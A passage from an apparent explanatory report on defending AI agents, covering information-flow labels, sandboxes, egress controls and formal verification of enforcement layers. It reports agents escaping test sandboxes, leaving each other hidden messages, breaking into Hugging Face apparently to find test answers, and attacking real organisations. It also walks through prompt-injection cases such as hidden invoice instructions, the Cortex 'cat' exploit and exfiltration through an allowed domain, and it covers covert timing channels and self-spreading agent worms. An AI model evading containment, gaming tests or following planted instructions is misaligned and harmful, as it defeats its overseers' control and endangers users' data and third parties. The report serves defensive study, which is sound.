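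2. The layer shows the owner the supplier number and the amount beside the invoice. She reads 400 on the invoice and rejects the 4,000.
3. She corrects the amount to 400 euros and endorses the supplier number.
4. The program looks up the account again. The register and the supplier number are now both trusted, so the account number is too.
5. The layer pays the 400 euros.

If she had endorsed the 4,000 without looking, the layer would have paid it. Trusted software could take over the routine cases by endorsing amounts that match an open purchase order.

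An exception also needs protection against the attacker. Under *robust declassification*, untrusted data can't influence the decision to release a secret. Kolluri and colleagues achieve this by allowing an email that meets either of their two policies. The owner of a contract can send it to her lawyer because her decision is trusted. Hidden text can't trigger the same email, because a decision made after reading that text is untrusted and the lawyer isn't on the contract's list of readers.

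APPA makes its exceptions narrower. An authority (a person, a fixed rule or another model) approves one exact call, and the approval doesn't change any labels. Permission to send one contract to the lawyer doesn't cover the next contract. When the layer blocks a call, APPA searches for ways to make it acceptable and reports them to the agent. The agent may need to complete an earlier step, get an approval, have registered software remove the sensitive parts, or move the work to a child branch.

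Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks with attacks such as poisoned memory, and on Bench-Corp, which has 20 longer office scenarios. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. APPA completed 64% to 77% of the tasks on AgentThreatBench and 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp, depending on the model and the prompt. Much of this completion rate depended on the suggested ways out. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion on Bench-Corp fell from 88% to 35% without the suggestions, and to 56.5% without child branches.

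The researchers configured two versions of FIDES themselves. These completed only 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks against them succeeded. This is weak evidence against FIDES, because the researchers' policies for it left out several of the benchmark's requirements, such as exact recipients and a required order of steps. On the memory tasks of AgentThreatBench, one of the FIDES versions completed more tasks than APPA with every model.

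### A theorem about every program

FIDES's guarantee applies to one particular agent loop. Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for every program in LLMbda, including programs that a model writes during the run. They checked the proof with Lean, a proof assistant.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the theorem compares probabilities instead of single outputs. Take two inputs that agree on everything the observer may see. Let μ(r) be the probability that the program finishes with result r, as the observer sees it, on the first input, and let ν(r) be the same for the second. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or stop at a policy check. According to the theorem, there is always a third set of probabilities ω such that

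μ(r) ≤ ω(r) and ν(r) ≤ ω(r) for every r, and Σ ω(r) ≤ 1.

Suppose an email says "Tuesday" in 90% of runs if a secret price is high, and "Thursday" in 90% of runs if it is low. Then ω would have to give each word at least 0.9, for a total of 1.8, which exceeds the limit of 1. So no LLMbda program can do this unless it may declassify the price. If the program always finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so they must be identical.

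The proof constructs ω using an altered version of the program that skips every computation with a label the observer may not see. This version behaves the same for both inputs and produces each visible result at least as often as the original does.

The theorem is *termination-insensitive*, which means that whether a run finishes may depend on a secret. If the probabilities of not finishing are d₁ and d₂, the two distributions can differ by at most

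½ Σ |μ(r) − ν(r)| ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2.

This leak may be small in one run, but it grows with repetition. When a program fails, CaMeL restarts it from ordinary software that its labels don't cover. Garby and colleagues show that an attacker who can adapt each attempt to the last could extract an entire secret this way, one bit at a time. LLMbda agents keep the retry loop inside the labelled program. The leak would return if an ordinary script restarted an LLMbda program and chose each new attempt based on whether the last one had finished.

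The theorem is also probabilistic, and it assumes that the probability of each reply depends only on the conversation so far. A model provider that carried information from one user's conversation into another's would break that assumption. The proof treats data sources and tools as parts of the program, so it relies on developers to label the real sources and tools correctly.

A program that endorses untrusted data gives up some integrity protection, but a second theorem shows that it still can't leak secrets through its results, whatever the attacker puts in that data. If the owner endorses a wrong amount, the firm may lose money, but that endorsement doesn't expose a contract.

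### The confinement problem

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the *confinement problem*: how to run another person's program on private data and be sure that it passes nothing on. The hardest part is blocking what he called *covert channels*, which were never intended for communication. For example, a program can signal to another by varying the computer's load, which the other program measures.

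An agent can also leak data through the time it takes to act. Suppose the owner's plan has the quarantined model compare an invoice with a rival supplier's contract before the firm pays. The invoice contains hidden instructions for the model to reason at length if the rival's price is above 1,000 euros and to answer at once if it isn't. The answer is the same in both cases, the owner endorses the correct amount, and the payment goes to the right account. But the payment leaves a few minutes later if the rival's price is high, and the supplier can see when the money arrived.

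The labels don't prevent this, because no labelled value contains the price. Costa and colleagues don't model timing or network packet length, and Kravchenko and colleagues exclude covert channels. The LLMbda theorem covers what a program produces and how often, but not how long it takes.

The owner can close this channel by having the layer hold all approved payments until six in the evening and send them in order of supplier number. The time of day then carries no information about the contract. But if the model can delay its answer past six, the supplier can still learn something from whether the money leaves today or tomorrow. If an attacker's program runs on the same computer as the assistant, it can measure the load without waiting for a payment, as in Lampson's example.

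## Isolating the machine the agent runs on

An attacker can run a program on the assistant's computer by getting the assistant to write and run it. Suppose supplier 17 sends its invoice as a spreadsheet with 300 lines, and the assistant writes a short program to add them up. The enforcement layer receives a single tool request, to run this program. If hidden text in the spreadsheet influenced the model, the program may also open the contracts folder and send the files to an outside address. The program does both without making another tool request, so the enforcement layer can't refuse either step.

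### A boundary below the tools

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why checks on tool requests aren't enough for agents that run code. The software around the agent can examine a command before it starts, but can't observe or control other programs that the command starts. Attackers use this to reach a forbidden program through a permitted one.

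Willison describes a case from March 2026. Cortex, an agent from the data company Snowflake, could run `cat`, a command that displays files, without a person's approval. Hidden text in a project's documentation made the agent run a `cat` command containing other commands that downloaded and started malware. Snowflake has fixed the flaw, but Willison distrusts all lists of safe commands. He prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process has permission to do.

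Adding a model that reviews each command doesn't solve the problem either. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode, which uses such a model, and claimed that the attack succeeds 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode, which had allowed the malware to start, blocked the command.

The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, is a better place for the boundary. A program can calculate in its own memory without help, but to open a file, send data or start another program, it has to make a *system call*, which is a request to the kernel. The operating system can therefore restrict a command and every program it starts, directly or indirectly. OpenAI does this in its coding agent, Codex.

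The disadvantage is that the kernel has little information about what an action means. If the assistant's program contacts the bank, the kernel receives a request to send encrypted data to a network address. It can block the connection, but it can't distinguish a payment of 400 euros from one of 4,000. The owner therefore needs two boundaries. One keeps programs on the assistant's machine from reaching the bank, and the other, a payment tool outside that machine, applies the rules on suppliers and amounts.

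### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

A *process sandbox* restricts a program while it runs on the ordinary system. Anthropic's open-source version uses features of Linux and macOS to limit which files a command can read or change. It sends the command's network traffic through a *proxy*, a program that forwards permitted requests and refuses the rest. The sandbox adds little delay, and a developer's usual tools keep working. But the command uses the same kernel as everything else on the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let it escape the sandbox.

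A *container* gives a program its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs, but a standard container shares the host's kernel. The program gVisor sits between the container and the kernel and handles most system calls itself. An attacker has to exploit a flaw in gVisor first, and even that gives only limited access to the host's kernel.

A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly endanger the host. The host's safety then depends on the *hypervisor*, the software that runs the virtual machine, and on the code that imitates its disks, screen and network card. Anthropic therefore warns in its secure deployment guide that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor. Firecracker, a hypervisor for small virtual machines, leaves out most of the imitated devices. It can start a machine in under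 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

| Boundary | What the program gets | What has to work correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox | The ordinary system, with limits on files and network | The host's kernel and the sandbox's rules |
| Standard container | Its own view of files, programs and network | The host's kernel and the container's settings |
| Container with gVisor | The same, with a separate layer for system calls | gVisor, and the part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses |
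| Virtual machine | Its own kernel and imitated hardware | The hypervisor, the imitated devices and the processor |

In every row, the trusted base also includes the proxy, if there is one, and whoever configures the boundary. A kernel mathematically proven correct would strengthen the isolation in the first two rows, but the Linux, macOS and Windows kernels have no such proof.

The good record of these mechanisms in Anthropic's products doesn't show how well they would contain an agent that is good at hacking and is trying to escape. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who had the model GPT 5.6-Cyber try to escape from virtual machines. It often succeeded, and the tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much software to contain such an agent. One of Schneier's readers quotes another passage from the test report, in which the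 agent froze a machine running Firecracker but didn't escape.

A sandbox needs to limit access to both files and the network, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out. Without network limits, a hijacked agent can send out every secret it can read. If only the network is limited, the agent can change system files to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

For the spreadsheet, the owner can make both limits very tight. The program needs to read one file and return one number, so she can run it in a container that holds a copy of the spreadsheet and has no network connection, then delete the container afterwards. Hidden text could still produce the wrong total, but it couldn't get a contract sent out, because the container holds no contracts and can't send anything.

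### Anthropic's three designs

Most agents need more access than that. Anthropic described in May 2026 how it had set the boundaries for three products.

**The chat service claude.ai** runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Each session gets its own files, which disappear when it ends. Code that goes wrong can't reach the user's computer, so Anthropic mainly had to protect its own systems and keep customers isolated from each other. But the agent can't work in the user's own folders or keep a workspace between sessions.

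Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine. It originally asked for approval before every file change, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Anthropic then added a process sandbox in which commands can read files and write inside the project folder but, by default, can't use the network. Within these limits, the agent mostly works without asking.

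The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic gives no figure for attacks prevented, but fewer prompts may improve safety indirectly, since the remaining ones are more likely to concern something unusual.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that, as of December 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. It covers only shell commands (text commands to the operating system) and the programs they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. If the invoice firm used Claude Code and the owner set the sandbox to block the contracts folder, shell commands couldn't open a contract, but the file-reading tool still could. She would have to block the folder in the permission rules as well.

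**Claude Cowork** is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to judge whether a command is dangerous, so it uses a virtual machine on the user's computer that contains only the folders the user selects. Each folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. A shortcut inside a permitted folder may point to a file elsewhere, so the software has to find where the shortcut leads before checking whether access is allowed.

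Cowork at first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, including the controlling program, which passes the model's requests to the tools, so no outside process could make exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, and a persuasive hidden instruction or a careless click can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox. When Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, however, the agent couldn't respond to the user, so Anthropic moved the controlling program out and left only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the code can use.

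Isolation also made Cowork harder to supervise. The monitoring software that companies run on employees' computers to look for suspicious activity can't inspect what happens inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

### Where to put the agent and its keys

Other developers have also kept the agent outside the sandbox and run its code inside. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes three prototypes, released in November, that do this for Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The agent runs normally on the user's computer and sends each command to a separate Linux system. That system can reach only the folders that the user shares with it and, through a proxy, a list of permitted hosts. Willison prefers this arrangement because the agent can't modify itself or its immediate surroundings,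 and because the boundary is easier to inspect. He also wants to try small, cheap models that are more vulnerable to prompt injection, and the sandbox's protection doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

The separation also helps protect passwords and access keys. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) reports that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents keeps credentials out of the environment where code from the model runs. A program inside still needs a way to use services that require a key. In one method, it receives a placeholder instead of the key, and a proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real key when the program sends a request to the right service. A hijacked program can leak the placeholder, but it is useless to anyone outside.

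Hiding a key doesn't prevent its misuse, though. If a proxy added the invoice firm's bank key to every request sent to the bank, a hijacked program could pay a thief without having access to the key. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the proxy in place of the compiler. The proxy therefore has to check what each request would do. Anthropic's proxy for Claude Code on the web does this for GitHub, a service that stores software projects. The sandbox holds only a limited credential, and before the proxy attaches the real one, it checks, for example, that the agent is changing only the branch of the project it is supposed to work on.

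### A harmful prompt from a colleague

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an employee pasted in a colleague's prompt, and Claude sent out the access keys to a cloud computing account in 24 of 25 runs. The keys were in a file outside the project. Limiting either Claude's file access or its network access would have been enough to stop the theft. Better judgement might not have stopped it, since Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

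The default settings would have provided only one of these limits. With Claude Code's sandbox on, commands can read most of the machine, including where such keys are usually stored. Codex also allows broad reading. OpenAI explains in *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026) that programming tools depend on files all over the computer, so restricting reads to the project would break much ordinary work. Both products therefore rely on blocking the network to protect secrets that commands can read.

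A block works only if the user can't easily lift it. An employee who trusts a colleague enough to paste his prompt may also approve the connection that the prompt requires. NVIDIA recommends company-wide lists of forbidden destinations and files that individual users can't override. At the invoice firm, the bookkeeper shouldn't be able to let the assistant connect to a new network destination, however ordinary the request looks.

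### What an allowed address permits

Traffic leaving a sandbox is called *egress*, and the usual way to control it is a list of permitted domains. A flaw in Cowork showed that such a list permits more than it appears to.

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the list. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The virtual machine worked as intended, and the proxy let the files through to the attacker's account because the destination was on the list.

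A network request involves at least three things: a destination d, a function f that the service should perform, and an account k on whose behalf it should act. A list D of domains tests only whether

d ∈ D.

A program that is allowed to reach a destination can use every function there, with any account for which it has a key. Anthropic concluded that adding a domain to the list is like granting a capability for everything reachable there. In this case the destination was right, and uploading files may well have been a legitimate function, but the account belonged to the wrong person.

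The fix also checks the account. A new proxy intercepts requests to Anthropic's servers and forwards only those that carry the token this virtual machine received for the session, so a request with the attacker's key fails. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests from any other customer's. But if an agent gained full control of the system inside the virtual machine, only two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms would survive, and the proxy is presumably not one of them.

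The same problem affects many common domains. Docker, which makes container software, warns that an agent allowed to contact github.com can reach everything other users have put there, and could use such material to send data out. GitLab, whose platform runs coding agents, adds that an agent that takes over a permitted service can also use that service's own network connections.

Checking functions and accounts is more work than checking domains. Most web traffic is encrypted, so by default the proxy in Anthropic's sandbox can check only the host name that a program gives it, and the program may be able to give a permitted name and reach a different host. To inspect a request, a proxy has to decrypt it and encrypt it again, and the sandbox has to accept the proxy's certificate. Some programs also ignore the setting that tells them to use a proxy. For containers, the deployment guide handles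 this by removing the network connection and leaving only a channel to the proxy, so a program that ignores the setting can't connect to anything.

If the invoice assistant's machine needs to reach the bank only to download statements, the owner shouldn't add the bank's address to the list of allowed addresses. She can instead provide a tool outside the sandbox that can only download this firm's statements.

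### What went wrong in 2026

Several AI developers lost control of agents during tests and training in 2026. In each case, people had made a false assumption about the boundary.

The most serious case was at OpenAI. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, recounts that from about April, agents in the company's training and testing systems were looking for a way onto the internet. The only network connection they were allowed was to a service that supplied software packages. By late May they had found unknown flaws in it, and they also used it to leave each other messages and divide up the work. In July they broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a test. The package service was part of the trusted base, because the isolation depended on it. All the sandboxes also shared it, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least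 common mechanism.

Human mistakes made the incident worse. An internal team noticed an agent's messages in late May and did nothing. OpenAI reacted in early July, when the traffic crashed the service, but rebuilt the machine without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

After OpenAI's incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. People had relied on the test environment being isolated, and the prompt described it as a simulation without internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, and Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Claude targeted one company because it had the same name as a fictional company in the test. In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before it was removed.

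Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) mentions that agents in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute invented online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies.

A sandbox can also fail to start without anyone noticing. On GitLab's platform, a job whose sandbox couldn't start used to run anyway, with only a warning in its log. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead, which is the fail-safe default. GitLab notes that the check isn't guaranteed to work for projects that supply their own container, because they also supply the sandbox program it looks for.

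Other failures come from trusted software outside the boundary. OpenAI warns that a command in the Codex sandbox can alter a file that the user's editor later runs with the user's full permissions. In October 2026, Willison reported an attack that the security firm Parameter Labs had found on ChatGPT's previews of web pages. The previews run in a sandbox inside the main page, but the main page accepted messages from them and inserted the contents without proper checks. The attack also used YouTube, a permitted domain that could return a script of the attacker's choice. A person who opened a shared link could lose private data until OpenAI fixed the flaw.

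Even after the owner has checked all of this, the machine may still send traffic she never thought of as communication. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot through the system that translates domain names into addresses. NVIDIA recommends limiting domain name lookups to a few trusted servers.

### Is sandboxing enough?

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the incidents point to a danger that separate sandboxes don't remove. A computer worm needs a way to take over a machine and a way to copy itself to the next one. With agents, text could hijack whichever agent reads it, and that agent could pass the text on. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, but they left instructions for each other in the shared package service, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. If agents belonging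 to thousands of different people exchanged text through email, chat and shared documents instead, a worm would have both a way to take over agents and a way to spread. Green also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, although nobody has yet seen such a worm outside a test.

Anthropic came close to a small version of this by accident. After the exercise with the harmful prompt, staff posted the working prompt in the company's chat to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read the chat, so staff added a marker to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

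Many security specialists reply that the boundaries of 2026 were simply bad. Thomas Ptacek thinks an openly available model from 2025 with the right tools could have escaped in the same way, and that the episode surprises only people who assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. Joshua Saxe, Meta's former technical lead for AI security, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew this could happen and didn't take basic precautions. The blogger Martin Alderson criticises OpenAI for allowing a very broad storage domain and for expecting a block on one type of web request to keep agents from writing to the internet. The head of the software company Coder argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different result, though his company has a commercial interest in the subject.

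The critics have the better case about the escapes themselves. An unpatched kernel, an ignored warning and an internet connection that nobody knew about are ordinary failures with standard remedies. The test that Schneier quotes is a reason for some caution, since many competent engineers would have chosen an off-the-shelf virtual machine.

But stronger sandboxes don't address Green's point about worms, because the worm travels through a permitted channel. The invoice assistant has to read emails from suppliers and reply to them. If one of its emails contains hidden instructions and a supplier's own assistant follows them, the worm can spread even if both sandboxes work perfectly.

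Whether such a text spreads depends roughly on

R = c · p,

where c is the number of other agents that each hijacked agent writes to and p is the chance that a recipient is hijacked and passes the text on. Above 1, the number of hijacked agents grows. With forty suppliers that all use assistants, the growth starts at p = 2.5%. The rate of 0.1% for single attempts in the Gray Swan benchmark would be far too low, giving R = 0.04. An attacker, however, would send out a text that had already worked in trials, and assistants built on the same model might then nearly all obey it, much as Claude obeyed the pasted prompt almost every time.

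A sandbox can lower c only by cutting off mail. The layer above it can do better by allowing only fixed sentences in mail to suppliers, so that even a hijacked assistant can't pass on the hidden text.

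## Proving that the enforcement layer is correct

A daily limit in the enforcement layer protects the firm only if the layer's code applies it correctly. Programmers usually look for mistakes by running code on examples. *Deductive verification* instead uses the program's text to prove that the program meets its specification on every input, and a computer checks each step of the proof. Nobody knows how to do this for a language model, but the enforcement layer is ordinary software and can be quite short.

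### A proof for the daily limit

Let s be the money that has left the firm's account today, and t the running total that the layer keeps. The rule is s ≤ 5,000, but the layer can only check t. A programmer would write the payment code together with what it assumes and what it promises, roughly like this:

```
handle(request):
  requires  s <= t and t <= 5000
  ensures   s <= t and t <= 5000

  if request is pay(account, a)
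       and account is in the register
       and a > 0
       and t + a <= 5000:
    t = t + a
    pay a euros              (s becomes s + a)
```

The first condition is a *precondition* and the second is a *postcondition*. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) describes Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research whose verifier checks such conditions before the program runs. Here both conditions are the same statement. A statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step is an *invariant*.

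At the start of the day, s and t are both 0, so the invariant holds. Now suppose it holds before some request. The model may request anything, but there are only three cases:

| Request | s afterwards | t afterwards | Why the invariant still holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anything other than a payment | s | t | Neither number changes |
| A payment that fails a check | s | t | Neither number changes |
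| A payment of a euros that passes | s + a | t + a | s ≤ t implies s + a ≤ t + a, and the layer has checked that t + a ≤ 5,000 |

At midnight both numbers return to 0. Every event therefore preserves the invariant, and by induction it holds after any number of events. Since s ≤ t ≤ 5,000, the firm never pays more than 5,000 euros in a day.

If the programmer forgot the check a > 0, the verifier would reject the program, because a negative payment would lower t without bringing any money back, and s could then exceed t.

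The owner never asked for s ≤ t, but the proof needs it because t ≤ 5,000 alone implies nothing about the money that has left. According to *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, researchers consider writing such auxiliary statements the main bottleneck in verification.

### From a simple model to the running program

This proof assumes that the layer never crashes and that numbers can be arbitrarily large. Real programs can crash and restart, and they store numbers in limited space. Engineers handle such details by *refinement*. They first prove the rule for a simple abstract model, then prove that everything the detailed program can do corresponds to something the model can do.

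Suppose the layer keeps t only in memory and restarts at noon, after paying 4,000 euros. The restart resets t to 0, so the assistant can pay another 5,000. In the abstract model, t returns to 0 only at midnight, so no step of the model corresponds to the restart and the refinement proof fails. The programmer can fix this by saving the new total to disk before sending each payment. If the computer crashes after saving but before sending, t includes a payment that was never sent, but s ≤ t still holds. If the layer paid first and saved afterwards, a crash could leave a payment uncounted.

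Integer overflow can cause a worse error. Suppose the program counts cents in signed 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If t is 100 and a hijacked model requests a payment of 2,147,483,647 cents, the sum wraps around to a negative number. That is below the limit, so the layer approves a payment of more than 21 million euros. Numbers in the abstract model never wrap around, so the refinement proof fails here too.

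A refinement proof reveals such errors only if the description of the detailed program includes restarts and numbers of limited size. If it omits restarts, the proof succeeds even though the error remains.

### Any action the model could return

Moon and Varshney use refinement to verify the software around an AI model. They represent the model as a procedure with no code, declared only to return a value of type `Action`, which lists the kinds of request the layer accepts. With no code to examine, the verifier has to allow for every value of that type. Verification researchers call this *havoc*.

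Their theorem compares an abstract model of the layer with its implementation. In each step, the AI chooses an action c, an event occurs at the boundary (such as a payment), and the layer moves to a new state. A refusal counts as an event without any effect. The policy P(x, c, e, x′) specifies whether the abstract model may go from state x to state x′ with action c and event e. Q(y, c, f, y′) is the corresponding policy for the implementation. The theorem has two premises:

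1. In every run of the abstract model, every step satisfies P, whatever actions the AI chooses.
2. The implementation refines the abstract model. Both start in matching states. From matching states, each step of the implementation has a counterpart in the model with the same action, a matching event and matching states afterwards. If the model's step satisfies P, the implementation's step satisfies Q.

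The conclusion is that every step of the implementation satisfies Q, whatever AI is choosing the actions.

To prove this, take any AI and any run of the implementation. The starting states match. Whenever the states match before a step, the abstract model can take a step with the same action, by the second premise, and the states match again afterward. By induction, the whole run has a counterpart in the model with the same sequence of actions. The first premise covers every possible sequence, so every step of that counterpart satisfies P. By the second premise, every step of the implementation satisfies Q.

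The proof assumes only that the AI produces a sequence of actions, so the theorem applies equally to a more capable AI. For the invoice assistant, the three cases in the table establish the first premise for the daily limit. The restart and the oversized number violate the second premise.

The theorem's usefulness depends on the list of actions. If an action consists of an account and an amount, the layer can check both. If the list includes "run this program", the theorem remains true, but that one permitted action can do anything the program can. Moon and Varshney therefore want developers of agent software to keep the list narrow.

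### The PocketFlow test

Moon and Varshney tried their method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents. A developer describes an agent as a graph of steps, and the action each step returns determines which step PocketFlow runs next. They verified this central loop for an interface with four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only in its workspace, call only the tools on a list, and take a limited number of steps.

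AI models wrote the specification, the abstract model and the proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the source code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the writing and repaired failed proofs. The researchers ran this process four times on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted all the final proofs and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens.

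Dafny then translated the verified program into Python. The researchers tested the Python version with both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. They believe this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework. The framework is very small, and they say the next test is to scale up to dozens of actions, as in larger frameworks such as LangChain.

### Proofs of empty specifications

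A proof is easy if the specification demands nothing. This is a particular risk when an AI writes both, so Moon and Varshney took two precautions. The AI call that writes the safety property receives a description of the interface and a template, but not the code, so it can't simply restate what the code does. The result must also pass three checks:

- The Dafny file has to be well formed.
- The proof has to fail when the researchers' software removes almost everything from its invariant.
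- The proof has to fail when a language model inserts a plausible mistake.

For comparison, the researchers also ran the process with the code visible. In the workflow that retrieves documents, the agent may open only documents on an approved list. The template had a field for tool calls but none for opened documents. With the code hidden, the AI recorded each opened document as a tool call, so the rule "every tool call is on the approved list" limited which documents the agent could open. When the code was visible, the AI correctly did not count opening a document as a tool call, and it left the list of tool calls empty. The rule was true only because there were no tool calls, and nothing restricted which documents the agent could open. Dafny accepted this version too, and it passed all three checks.

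The same thing could happen with the daily limit. Suppose the specification requires only that t ≤ 5,000, and the program never updates t. Then t stays at 0 all day, the verifier accepts the program, and the assistant can make any number of payments, as long as none exceeds 5,000 euros.

Moon and Varshney propose an additional check that each field in the safety rule can change during a run. For the invoice assistant, the programmer could prove that a payment of 100 euros raises t by 100. This check catches only empty rules, so a programmer who typed 50,000 instead of 5,000 would still get a valid proof of the wrong limit.

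### seL4

The layer also depends on the operating system beneath it. seL4 is a *microkernel*, which keeps only the most basic functions in the kernel and leaves the rest, such as device drivers, to ordinary programs. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes. The proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, has two refinement steps, first from an abstract specification to a detailed, executable one, and then from there to the C code.

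Their proof already treated user programs much as Moon and Varshney treat the AI. It assumes that a program may change anything it can access in any way, so the proof covers hostile programs as well as faulty ones. The firm could run the enforcement layer and the assistant's own programs side by side on such a kernel. The kernel proofs would help establish that those programs can't tamper with the layer, which was the first of Anderson's three requirements, but they would not establish anything about the layer's payment rules.

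The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and took about 2.2 person-years to design and program. The proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, although 9 of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants. Work on invariants took 80% of the effort in the first refinement step.

The proof of the C code revealed 144 defects. Student projects and a port to another processor had found 16 before that. Many of the 144 were simple typing errors, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or make it insecure.

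Later changes took widely varying amounts of effort. One new function, which combined several existing ones, took a day to program and less than a week to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions that many other proofs relied on.

seL4 has since added proofs about security. In some configurations, they show that one program can't change another's data, interfere with its resources or learn its secrets without permission. The project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code. During the same period, people did find defects in unverified parts, including the code that starts the kernel and the support for several processors.

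This is the project's own account, but other researchers have had a similar experience with CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. They tested it with random programs for six years of processor time and found no case where the then-current version produced wrong code. They did find such cases in every other compiler they tested.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the kernel's proofs. The kernel's developers have not proved the correctness of roughly 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, or of roughly 1,200 lines that start the system. They also assume that the hardware works as described. Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, must behave correctly too, because they could otherwise overwrite the kernel.

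### Proving the policy engine

The owner couldn't realistically repeat even a small part of such a proof every time she changed a payment rule. Cedar, the permissions language, keeps policies separate from the program that evaluates them, so proofs about that program remain valid when she changes a policy.

*How We Built Cedar* lists seven properties that the developers proved with Lean. For example, Cedar refuses a request if any satisfied policy forbids it or if no satisfied policy permits it. The order of the policies makes no difference, and evaluation always finishes. Most of the 5,714 lines of proof concern the *validator*, which checks policies for errors in advance, and only 347 concern how Cedar evaluates policies and reaches a decision.

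These proofs apply to a 1,673-line model, but Amazon's customers use a separate 15,693-line program written in Rust. The developers thought tools for proving Rust programs correct were not ready and code generated from Lean would be hard to maintain, so instead they send millions of random policies and requests to both versions every day and compare the answers.

Trying to prove properties of the model revealed 4 bugs, and random testing revealed another 21. The tests missed others, including one where the Rust program mishandled the operator `in`, which checks, for example, whether a user belongs to a group. The developers have fixed that bug, but it shows that a proof about a model doesn't guarantee that the running program gives the right answer.

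The exact wording of the properties also matters. In the earlier example of a payment request without an amount, Cedar ignored the policy that forbade large payments. This doesn't contradict the first property, since a policy that produces an error isn't satisfied. Another of the seven properties is that no policy can produce a type error if the validator accepts the policies and the request has the form the owner declared. To prevent this error, the owner has to run the validator, declare that every payment request has an amount, and reject requests that don't have the declared form.

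*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Google DeepMind to control agents that run commands. The system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, works out from the system calls what the command did, and keeps the results only if the policy allows them. The policy engine is written in Lean, and the prototype runs the same definitions that the proofs are about, which avoids having two versions of the engine. The researchers proved, for example, that a refused action leaves the recorded security labels unchanged. Users can also prove properties of their own policies, such as that an agent cannot access the network after reading a sensitive file.

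These proofs start from a list of actions such as "copy" and "upload". The software that derives this list from system calls has no proof of correctness. Sistla and colleagues test it with random inputs and include it in the trusted base, along with the operating system kernel and the Lean compiler.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean. If the policy forbids the call, the system searches for a similar one that the policy allows and returns it as a suggestion, with a machine-checked proof. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without this protection and none with it. The protected agents' success rate didn't change significantly when they received feedback on refusals.

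### What AI does to the cost of proofs

AI can write proofs without becoming part of the trusted base, because a small, conventional program checks them. An invalid proof wastes time but does no other harm. In early 2026, the main limitation was that AI often failed to find a valid proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example in which two reasoning models couldn't prove a typical theorem from the seL4 project.

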